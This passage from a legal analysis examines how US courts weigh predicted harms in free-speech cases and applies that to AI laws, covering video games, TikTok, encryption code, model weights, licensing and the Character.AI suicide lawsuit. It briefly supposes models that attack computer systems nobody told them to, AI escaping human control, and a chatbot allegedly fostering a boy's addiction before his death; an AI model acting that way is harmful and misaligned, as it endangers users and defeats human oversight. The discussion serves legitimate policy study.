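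California's evidence came mainly from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. Scalia agreed with the appeals court that nearly all of the research showed correlation, not causation. If a survey finds that children who play violent games also get into more fights, the games may have made them aggressive, or aggressive children may prefer violent games. An experiment can settle this by assigning the games at random. But Scalia found only tiny effects in the studies, such as children feeling more aggressive or making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. In one study, they were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore".

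Anderson's testimony in a similar lawsuit hurt California's case more. He had said that violent games affected children about as much as violence on television did, and that the same effects appeared in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played Sonic the Hedgehog or looked at a picture of a gun. California had not restricted cartoons, so Scalia doubted that the state's real aim was to prevent aggression. The law also let a parent, aunt or uncle buy a child any of these games. The industry already had a voluntary rating system that kept most of the games away from unaccompanied children, and Scalia did not think that closing the remaining gap was a compelling interest.

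Justice Breyer, dissenting, also applied a strict test but thought California had passed it. He cited studies that followed children over time, randomized laboratory experiments, brain scans and reviews of the literature. He admitted that experts disputed these findings and that he, like most judges, lacked the training to say who was right. But several associations of doctors and psychologists had reviewed the research and found a significant risk, and he would have deferred to a legislature that agreed with them. Scalia replied that if Breyer could not say whether the studies were right, the state had not met its burden, which means that under Scalia's approach the speaker wins when experts disagree.

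Justice Thomas dissented on historical grounds, so the studies were irrelevant to his conclusion. In his view, the founding generation did not think freedom of speech included a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He warned the majority against assuming that a new technology is just like an old one, and described games then in development that would let players feel physical sensations. He also worried that the ruling would require evidence "that may not be realistically obtainable given the nature of the phenomenon". This worry is more serious for catastrophes such as human extinction, which researchers can't study in controlled trials, than for video games, where psychologists can repeat their experiments with more children and better measurements.

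### Terrorist groups and TikTok

A year before *Brown*, the Court had allowed the federal government to restrict speech on much less evidence. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a ban on "material support" for foreign groups that the State Department lists as terrorist organisations. The challengers wanted to teach such groups how to resolve disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The government feared that any help would free a group's other resources for violence and make it look more legitimate. The Court upheld the ban as applied to this teaching without requiring proof that such lessons had ever led to an attack. In his *Brown* dissent, Breyer wrote that the Court in *Holder* had applied strict scrutiny but deferred to the government's national security judgements. Although he had dissented from that ruling too, he reasonably asked why California's legislature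 deserved no deference at all.

The Court similarly deferred to Congress in the TikTok case. A 2024 law banned distributing or maintaining the video app in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it to an owner outside Chinese control. The government feared that China might obtain the personal data of TikTok's 170 million American users and might secretly change what the app showed them. Both were hypothetical risks that officials had inferred from Chinese law, China's past conduct and the way the app worked.

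In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law a week after hearing argument. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, although Justice Sotomayor thought it clearly did. The Court then applied intermediate scrutiny because the law depended on who controlled TikTok, not on what its users said.

The Court based its decision entirely on the first fear. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, or that China could misuse it, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting such information. Citing *Turner*, the Court answered that legislators often have to forecast events for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable". It accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that China might never have used ByteDance to obtain American users' data. But China had spent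 years building datasets about Americans for its intelligence services, and Chinese law could compel ByteDance to cooperate. According to the government, ByteDance had also declined to agree to stop sending American data to China. The Court concluded that Congress could reasonably infer from this evidence that China might use ByteDance to get the data.

The Court did not decide whether the fear of secret manipulation could have justified the law, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over its concerns about data alone. TikTok had argued that the fear of manipulation was about content, so the whole law should face strict scrutiny. Justice Gorsuch was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the manipulation rationale, since others might call what the government described as covert manipulation editorial discretion. The appeals court, by contrast, had assumed that strict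 scrutiny applied and ruled that both concerns were compelling reasons for the law.

The Court also treated alternatives differently than it had in *Brown*. TikTok proposed disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing and a security agreement that it had negotiated with officials for two years. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government did not have to choose the least restrictive of these. Gorsuch, who doubted that the law was content neutral, argued that the alternatives would probably fail anyway, because a warning would not protect the people in a user's contact list and Chinese government agents would not fear American fines. He conceded that predicting what a foreign adversary will do requires "large elements of prophecy".

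### California's election deepfakes

*Kohls v. Bonta* challenges California's laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings or videos, often made with AI. California predicted that fakes about candidates and elections would deceive voters and weaken trust in the result. A judge provisionally blocked one of these laws in 2024, according to Perrino.

People were already making deepfakes, but the harm to elections was a prediction. To prove it, a state would need evidence that deepfakes change how people vote, or whether they vote, and that candidates can't undo the damage by exposing them. A count of deepfakes in circulation shows neither, just as California's sales figures for violent games would not have shown that the games made anyone violent.

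A law that applies only to deceptive material about elections also depends on what the material says, so *Brown* is a closer precedent than *TikTok*. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) considers the harm from AI-generated political misinformation well documented and wants courts to rethink First Amendment doctrine so that states can respond. But she concludes that existing doctrine protects most of this material. Even a documented harm may therefore not justify a ban on speech that falls outside the unprotected categories.

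### Why some predictions were enough

The level of scrutiny explains much of the difference between these cases, but not all of it. On Breyer's reading, *Humanitarian Law Project* and *Brown* both involved strict scrutiny, yet the federal government won and California lost. The most obvious difference is that the federal government had a national security claim. The cable law survived without one, helped by a content-neutral rule and a long record. California had neither a neutral rule nor a security claim, and its record did not persuade the Court.

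To see how these factors would work for AI, suppose a federal law required developers to pass a security inspection before releasing any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and a court had already decided that the First Amendment covers the release. Congress might have relied only on the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, or it might have relied on laboratory tests in which several such models broke into protected computer networks.

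#### Content

A court would probably treat the inspection law as content neutral. The U.S. Supreme Court called the TikTok law neutral partly because the company could not escape it by changing its speech. A developer whose model exceeds the computation limit could not escape the inspection law that way either. A ban on releasing models that explain how to culture a pathogen is different, because a developer could comply by training its model to refuse the question, which changes what the model says.

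Under intermediate scrutiny, a law based on the thought experiment should fail for lack of substantial evidence. A law based on the laboratory tests would have a good chance of surviving. Congress would still have to infer that a model that breaks into a test network could break into a real one, but *Turner* allows such inferences.

Strict scrutiny would be harder to satisfy, even with test results. Under *Brown*, a court might ask whether a test measures serious harm or only something loosely related to it, such as a model's score on a biology exam, and whether the model adds to a danger that already exists. If a search engine is equally helpful to a would-be poisoner, the court might wonder why the law ignores search engines, as Scalia wondered about Bugs Bunny cartoons. Testers can answer this with a comparison group. Suppose that 30 of 100 volunteers complete a dangerous laboratory task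 with a model's help. If 28 of another 100 complete it with only a search engine, the model makes very little difference. If only 3 do, the government has much better evidence that the model itself adds to the danger.

#### National security

Courts defer to the government on national security partly because information about threats can be hard to obtain. In *TikTok* the Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's "informed judgment", which presupposes that the government has some information. The terrorist groups in *Humanitarian Law Project* had already been violent, and China had already collected Americans' data, but a hypothetical AI such as the paperclip maximiser has no past conduct for a court to consider.

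Laboratory tests would supply some of the missing evidence, since they show what a model can do. The government would still need evidence that somebody is likely to use the model to cause harm, or that the model might cause it without instructions. Intelligence about a group trying to obtain a weapon would help show that misuse is likely, and repeated tests in which a model attacked systems that nobody had told it to attack would help show that it might act without instructions.

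Who makes the prediction also matters. In both cases, the Court deferred to the federal government, which is responsible for foreign affairs. California could claim expertise in the safety of its own residents, but a judge would have less reason to trust its assessment of Chinese spies or foreign terrorists. The same evidence might therefore be more persuasive in defence of an act of Congress than of a state law.

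#### A foreign adversary

The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *TikTok* that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would require a separate inquiry. ByteDance was subject to the laws of China, which Congress had designated a foreign adversary. A law to stop the Chinese government from obtaining an American company's model weights would partly resemble the TikTok law, and test results could show why the weights were worth protecting. A law against releasing the same model to Americans would resemble it much less.

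This factor is almost useless in the thought experiment, because the feared adversary is the AI itself, which is not a foreign government and doesn't yet exist. Legislators could argue that a system beyond human control would be worse than a hostile state, but they would be relying on the prediction they are supposed to prove.

#### The legislative record

Congress held three years of hearings on cable television, and even that record was not enough at first. Before the TikTok law, officials spent about five years documenting their concerns and trying to address them. A record about the paperclip maximiser could be just as long, with testimony from many distinguished witnesses, and still contain no observation of a dangerous model. If a court sent such a case back for 18 months of fact-finding, as in *Turner*, it is unclear what facts anyone would look for. If the record included laboratory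 tests, the parties could at least try newer models and question the testers.

Some evidence from these tests may have to stay secret, because publishing exactly how a model helped with a weapon might help somebody else build one. In *TikTok*, the Court relied only on the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed. Gorsuch thought that using evidence hidden from TikTok's lawyers would raise obvious constitutional concerns. A government that wants to rely on these tests should therefore publish what it can, such as success rates and the design of the comparison, and leave out the weapon instructions.

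Legislators may also have several fears at once. The TikTok law survived because Congress would have passed it for the better-supported reason alone. An AI law whose sponsors talk about extinction might survive in the same way if the record shows that Congress was mainly worried about break-ins and had good evidence of them. The sponsors would be wise to make that clear before the vote, since the Supreme Court looked at the House committee's report on the TikTok law to work out what Congress had wanted.

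#### Narrower alternatives

A challenger to the inspection law could point out that AI companies already test their own models, just as the games industry rated its own games. This argument might be strong under strict scrutiny, since the voluntary ratings helped defeat California's law. But Alito noted that the industry had adopted those ratings under threat of federal regulation, and that in 2004, 69% of unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds could buy games rated for ages 17 and over. Voluntary testing of AI could have the same weakness, and a government could check by comparing what companies promise with what they do.

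A court can't use the paperclip story to compare safeguards, because their effectiveness depends on how capable the imaginary machine is. If it can outwit any safeguard, only a ban would work, and if it can't, an off switch may be enough. Testers can, however, run a real model with its safeguards on and then off. If the safeguards prevent nearly every break-in, even when skilled people try to defeat them, requiring them is a narrower alternative to a ban. If the safeguards are easy to remove once anyone can download the weights, the government has a better argument for restricting release.

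## From encryption code to model weights: is releasing a model speech?

A ban on publishing model weights restricts free speech only if publishing them is speech. American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials inferred a hypothetical risk from the long use of secret codes in war. They predicted that if good encryption spread abroad, American intelligence agencies would lose access to the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

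### Snuffle and the export licence

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in two programs in the language C, and later translated the programs almost word for word into English instructions. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of this. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all of it, including the paper.

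Bernstein sued in February 1995, and Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech. She found "no meaningful difference" between a programming language and German or French, in a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 1996). That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. By then the government had moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote new rules. Patel struck those down too in August 1997, but let the government keep enforcing them during its appeal.

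Under the Commerce Department's rules, posting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it if foreigners could download it. Sending the code abroad on a floppy disk required a licence, but sending it in a printed book did not. A foreign reader could therefore still get the program by typing in the code from the book.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher explained that a computer can't run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that control the machine. People write source code partly for each other, and cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a computer without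 informing anybody. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, as AI agents now do, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech in order to control its effects.

The panel then found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, let them delay indefinitely and allowed no appeal to a court. It did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny or consider how much damage Snuffle might do, so the most famous victory for "code is speech" gives very little guidance about how much proof of future harm a government needs. Fletcher also emphasised that her ruling was narrow, since much software is surely not expressive.

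Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had generalised from an unusual user. Bernstein wanted to discuss his method with other academics, but most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt something. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone else. The same problem arises with open-weight models, which many more people download to use than to study.

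In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government first relaxed its rules on open-source encryption, and the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003 Patel ruled that he lacked standing, the legal stake needed to sue.

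The panel's opinion therefore doesn't bind any court, though judges and lawyers still cite its reasoning. Patel's rulings don't bind other judges either. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that "code is speech" was always a misreading. He reads *Bernstein* as supporting only the claim that something can be speech even though it is code. That claim doesn't settle whether a particular piece of code is speech, or whether a law targets what the code expresses or what it does.

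### How courts came to look at what code does

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs along with his textbook on computers and the law. The government let him export the printed book but required a licence for the programs. A trial judge ruled for the government in 1998, reasoning that people overwhelmingly export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed him and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The ruling is binding in Ohio and three other states, so it is a firmer precedent than *Bernstein*.

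But the Sixth Circuit added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. It called for intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. Under the standard of proof the court took from the first *Turner* cable television ruling, however, the government still could not rely on conjecture. The court found that the record did not settle whether national security outweighed the exchange of code.

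*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how a government or a company can win under that test. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under a federal copyright law, and a judge ordered him to take it down. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order. The court said that a blueprint or recipe has no effect until a person understands it and decides to act, whereas a program can produce its result almost at once. It treated the order as content neutral because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, regardless of what a programmer might learn from reading the code.

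This reasoning helps distinguish a model from the hydrogen bomb article. Morland's readers would have needed a weapons industry and several years to build a bomb. A person who downloads a capable model needs suitable hardware, and the model may then carry out a computer attack even if the person understands none of the steps. The difference is smaller for a biological weapon, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

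The litigation over printable guns raised the question of what to do while the facts are uncertain. In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department told it to remove them, relying on the same arms rules it had first applied to Snuffle. The company asked for a preliminary injunction to let it publish during the lawsuit. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit refused by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The only injunction at issue was the one the company wanted against the government, although Rozenshtein describes the majority as upholding an injunction against distributing the files. The State Department settled with the company in 2018, and several states then went to court to keep the files off the internet.

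The Fifth Circuit's majority reasoned that wrongly denying an injunction would delay the company's speech, while wrongly granting one would put the files online permanently. Judge Warren relied on the same "disparity of risk", and the reasoning fits open-weight models well, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But every digital publication is hard to recall, even a harmless one, so irreversibility should count in the government's favor only if the government also has good evidence that the file is dangerous.

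Mark and Scher list several later cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software. In 2008, a judge in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although he argued that code is speech. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected security researchers' objections to the copyright law at issue in *Corley*, reasoning that any burden on expressive code was incidental to the law's purpose. Mark and Scher conclude that the government usually wins these cases because courts accept its interest in controlling what the software does, not because they think software can't be speech. That seems a fair summary, though copyright laws and arms rules addressed harms that were much better understood than the escape of an AI system.

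### What weights are

Source code and weights do different jobs. Consider a toy spam filter that counts two words in an email. A programmer writes source code containing the formula

score = *a* × (uses of "free") + *b* × (uses of "meeting") + *c*

and an instruction to treat the email as spam if the score is above zero. The programmer doesn't choose the numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. The training program starts with arbitrary values, tries the formula on thousands of emails that people have already sorted, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce its mistakes. Suppose that it ends with *a* = 2, *b* = −1.5 and *c* = −1. An email that uses "free" twice and "meeting" once then scores

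(2 × 2) − (1.5 × 1) − 1 = 1.5,

so the filter treats it as spam. Those three numbers are the weights.

In this filter, anyone can see that the word "free" counts against an email. A large language model has billions of weights, and a single weight has no obvious meaning because it can affect answers about cooking as well as chemistry. Reading 7 billion weights at one per second would take about 220 years, and the reader would still not know what the model could do. Researchers can learn some of how the model works by running it and analysing the results with other software, but this is more like examining an organism than reading a text.

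Weights also differ from object code. Few people can read object code, but a compiler produces it by translating a program that somebody wrote. Weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote, nor are they a copy of the human writing in the training data, although models do sometimes memorise passages.

### The case that releasing weights is conduct

In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a defence of California's frontier-model bill SB 1047, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them or can read them. The Supreme Court has sometimes protected conduct, such as burning a flag, when the person means to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. Salib and colleagues point out that a file of weights meets neither condition. A law that restricts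 releasing the file because of what the model can do therefore restricts a function rather than a message.

Rozenshtein's earlier article reaches the same conclusion because people mainly use weights to make a computer perform inference, which means running the model on a new input. One could reply that weights also communicate something to researchers, who study them to learn how models work. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over and let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If conveying information about itself were enough to make something speech, everything would be speech, including a bank robbery that showed onlookers how to rob a bank.

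Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in the conference presentation *Securing the Weights*, similarly argue that weights are predominantly functional and that distributing them is conduct. They accept that listeners may have rights in a model's outputs, but distinguish these from the machinery that produces them. They also point out that security researchers regard weights as valuable assets that thieves might steal or misuse. That supports a law against theft but shows little about whether free speech law covers weights, since publishers also guard books before publication, and books are covered.

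The condition that expression convey a particular message is the weakest part of the case. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court said that expression does not need a clear message to be protected, and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings and the poem "Jabberwocky" as examples. The argument from function is stronger because it doesn't depend on this condition.

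But a law about weights can target ideas rather than function. Suppose a state banned the release of any model trained mainly on socialist books. Even though nobody wrote the model's weights or could read them, the state would be suppressing ideas, and a court should strike the ban down. Salib and colleagues could accept this, since they concede that some laws about AI would be unconstitutional, including one that forbade AI systems to criticise the government. Their argument therefore has to consider the reason for a restriction as well as the nature of the file. It works best for a law that applies to any model that fails a test of dangerous capability, whatever its subject or source.

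Rozenshtein also concedes that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against regulation, though he thinks the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. He further concedes that restricting weights might infringe the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game infringes players' rights even though they never read its object code. He replies that most people use AI through a company's servers and don't need the weights. That is true, but it is less convincing for someone whose only practical way to use a particular model privately, or to modify it, is to download it.

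### The case that a language model is a compilation

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, divides an AI system into algorithms, which are instructions, and weights, which are data. Courts often allow governments to restrict instructions, so he would apply intermediate scrutiny to most algorithms. He argues that a language model's weights deserve more protection because they represent a large collection of human speech. Mark and Scher think algorithms have the stronger claim to protection, because engineers write and discuss algorithms but not individual weights.

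Like Barthold, Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* and compares a developer's choice of training data with an editor's judgement. He adds that a language model's training data is all expression, so he sees the model as a curated compilation of speech, like an anthology. A developer who trained one model on transcripts from Fox News and another on transcripts from MSNBC would get noticeably different answers. He concludes that a model has a point of view reflecting its makers' choices, and that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

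Paradis also denies that model weights fall outside the First Amendment because people can't read them. Nobody can hear a song by looking at the pits on a compact disc, or see a photograph by reading its digital file. Both need software to decode them, but a ban on distributing either would plainly restrict speech. He acknowledges that weights transform their sources far more than a music file does and don't reproduce them faithfully, but he finds no rule in existing law that makes this difference matter.

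A decoded music file gives the listener the song that somebody recorded. A person who runs a language model receives new text that depends on their question, rather than the compilation its developer selected, and often can't tell which sources influenced it. This difference should matter because it weakens the comparison between a model and an anthology, whose readers see the works chosen for it.

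A larger version of the spam filter is a counterexample to the argument from inputs. Its developers might select millions of emails, decide which kinds to emphasise and train a model on them. The inputs are all speech, selecting them takes judgement, and the result is an unreadable file of numbers. By Paradis's reasoning, the filter's weights would be speech too, and a law requiring hospitals to buy only filters that pass a reliability test would face strict scrutiny, which can't be right. He could reasonably answer that a filter sorts language while a chatbot produces it, but then the protection would have to come from the outputs, not the compilation.

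Paradis's comparison with music has another difficulty. The Supreme Court does protect music, but in *Ward*, the Central Park case, it applied only intermediate scrutiny because the city cared about the volume and not the songs. Even if weights are speech, a rule about a model's ability to break into computers might be more like a rule about volume. Paradis also allows more room for regulation than his title suggests. He thinks laws can sometimes survive strict scrutiny in national security cases, and that a ban on AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs would have support in existing law.

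The Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours open models, makes a simpler argument that the First Amendment covers model weights. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) told the federal agency, which was then studying open models, that weights are like object code. They rely on Patel's 1996 ruling, in which she said that the First Amendment protects a player-piano roll even though it communicates only with the piano. She also listed manuals, recipes and technical information about hydrogen bombs as functional material that is still speech.

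This is weak authority for protecting weights. The appeals panel decided the case on narrower grounds, and Rozenshtein notes that it explicitly declined to rule on object code. Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they write that the panel found object code unprotected. The comparison to a piano roll is also imperfect, because a piano roll plays a tune that somebody composed, while a language model's weights can produce a sonnet, a tax return or a computer virus.

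Chilson and Whitehair are more persuasive about the other people a restriction would affect. Websites that host models, developers who build on them and users who create their own work with them may all have speech interests. Chilson and Whitehair also argue that a law requiring developers to train models to give answers the government prefers would be content-based and deserve strict scrutiny. They compare models with electricity, arguing that governments don't regulate power stations to stop customers from burning down their houses, and so should punish harmful uses of AI instead of restricting the models. The comparison works for a model on a company's servers, where the company can cut off a dangerous customer, but it fits open weights much less well because the developer can't cut off someone who has already downloaded them.

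A court may not have to decide whether releasing weights is speech. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law anyway. A judge who follows *Corley* could assume that releasing weights is partly expressive and apply intermediate scrutiny to a law based on capability. The case would then depend on the government's evidence. Rational basis review would apply if the judge fully accepted the conduct argument, and strict scrutiny would apply if Paradis is right.

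### When a licensing scheme could survive

If releasing a model is speech, a government requirement that developers get approval before each release would be a prior restraint, but *Freedman v. Maryland* shows how such a scheme can be lawful. Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because an exhibitor whose film the censors rejected had to sue, prove that the film deserved protection and wait an unknown time for a decision.

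Mark and Scher combine *Freedman* with later rulings into four safeguards. The encryption rules that the Ninth Circuit panel considered show what can go wrong with each, and a hypothetical licence for AI models shows how a legislature might do better.

| Safeguard | Encryption export rules | A stronger licence for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Officials could refuse an export that they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. | The law names the dangerous capabilities and the test results that justify refusal. |
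| Prompt decision | Officials had 90 days, but no limit applied once they referred an application to the President. | The agency must decide by a fixed date, or the developer may release the model. |
| Judicial review | An applicant could not appeal a final decision to a court. | A court reviews every refusal quickly. |
| Burden on the state | The government did not have to go to court or prove that publication was dangerous. | The agency must go to court and prove that the model meets the standard for refusal. |

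The burden of proof is the most difficult of these for hypothetical risks. Mark and Scher want AI licensing to resemble the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, where a company must show that its product is safe. But their list of safeguards that make licensing constitutional includes putting the burden of proof on the government. These requirements conflict whenever the evidence is unclear. Suppose that 12 of 100 volunteers complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, and 8 of 100 do so without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the developer could release the model if the agency had to prove danger, but not if the developer had to prove safety.

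Two cases suggest possible ways around the conflict. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, three Justices thought a city didn't have to go to court to justify each refusal, because its officials were not judging the content of particular films. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a content-neutral permit system for events in parks did not need the full *Freedman* procedure. Mark and Scher infer that a content-neutral AI licence wouldn't need any of the *Freedman* safeguards. That goes slightly too far, because the Court in *Thomas* still required adequate standards and effective review by the courts.

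Not every licence would qualify as content neutral. Mark and Scher accept that a court might find safety tests content based, because testers usually judge a language model by the text it produces. They recommend borrowing test categories from companies' own safety policies to show that a rule targets only serious risks. They also think the risk of a model helping with biological weapons would persuade a court more easily than the risk of losing control over an AI system, which some judges may find too abstract. Critics could add that the tests affect lawful speech indirectly. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations, so retraining a model to pass a safety test might also change answers that the government has no right to control.

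How officials run the scheme also matters. Salib and colleagues think that a state could lawfully refuse to let a developer release a model that designs a biological weapon when testers ask, even if nobody yet knows how to fix the problem. They compare this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But they expect a court would object if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet. A developer would expose such conduct through judicial review. Export law remains a poor model here because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so an order such as the US government's June 2026 export directive could revive part of Bernstein's complaint.

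A sensible scheme would also treat access through an API differently from the release of weights. An agency could let a company offer a model on its own servers under a provisional licence, watch for misuse, and withdraw permission if new tests revealed a danger. It can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it has a stronger reason to finish its tests before release. A court should still hold the agency to the deadline, because an agency that could extend its review whenever it remained uncertain could block a release indefinitely.

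## The Character.AI case: are a chatbot's outputs speech?

The text that a running model produces looks much more like speech than the model's weights do. One of the first American judges to consider whether such text is speech did so in May 2025, in a lawsuit about the death of a 14-year-old boy.

### The death and the lawsuit

Sewell Setzer used Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional characters played by a large language model. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and fell in love with it. In *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, Brittain (2025) reported her allegation that he took his own life moments after telling the chatbot he would come home. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, and Google, where engineers had first built the model.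 Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* lists product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices among her claims.

Character Technologies asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the case before the two sides gathered evidence. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly caused a minor's suicide. It also argued that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech, partly because she wanted a court order changing how the chatbots worked.

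Garcia's case was about a harm that had already happened to a particular person. A court could read that person's conversations and ask whether a warning or an age check would have made a difference. It would still have been hard to prove that the chatbot caused the death. Barthold points out that many people use chatbots and some people kill themselves, so some suicides will follow a chatbot conversation by coincidence. American law also doesn't usually hold a defendant liable for another person's suicide. But there was evidence to argue about, which there can't be for a conversation that might one day help someone start a pandemic.

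Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. Goldman explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway thought this allegation enough, for the time being, to infer that Google knew the product was defective. A warning too vague to justify banning a product in advance may therefore still help to show, after a death, that a company knew of the danger.

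### What Conway decided

On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She did not decide whether the chatbot's output was speech, writing only that she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the company could have raised the point again once there was evidence. Some accounts of the ruling went further than she did. Courthouse News reported that she had said large language models are not speech, and the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, wrote that the First Amendment did not apply.

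Conway's main complaint was that the defendants compared chatbots with media that the First Amendment already protects without explaining how they were similar. She wrote that they had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman considers this plainly wrong, since stringing words together is what speech is, and thinks she should have asked who was speaking, which does seem to be the harder question. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had answered it in a brief opposing the company, arguing that nobody intends what a chatbot produces and that a court in any case needed facts before it could decide.

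Conway did agree that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to the Free Speech Center. But this helped the company only if the chatbots' output is speech. Goldman also finds the argument uncomfortable in a case where the listener was allegedly addicted to what he received and harmed himself.

She treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in it, such as the lack of age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because an app's design is part of its maker's expression and nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly on the ground that expression doesn't lose protection by being engaging. But some defects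 are easier to separate from expression than he allows. A missing button for reporting harmful chats has little to do with any message, though a character's claim to be a real person, which Garcia also complained about, is part of the dialogue.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised the ruling, and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged an early review. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal that early, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. The case had settled by March 2026, when Barthold published his paper, so it produced no final answer. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Barthold complains that two other courts drew on the same Supreme Court opinion as Conway in 2025, but those cases were about social media. They were *NetChoice v. Bonta* in the Ninth Circuit and a suit against TikTok in a North Carolina court.

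### The developer as editor

That opinion comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expressive, much like editing a newspaper, and that a state can't change the mix merely because it prefers a different one.

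Barthold extends this to chatbots by citing Google's image generator, which produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system. He infers that the public already treats outputs as the result of a company's choices. The episode shows that a developer controls a model's general tendencies, but not that anyone at Google chose a particular picture. Nobody there seems to have wanted the pictures that caused the complaints.

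Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this problem in her separate opinion in *Moody*. Suppose a platform tells an AI system to remove hateful posts, and the system uses a large language model to decide which posts are hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice. She didn't answer the question, but Conway relied on her opinion in doubting that a chatbot's replies reflect any such choice.

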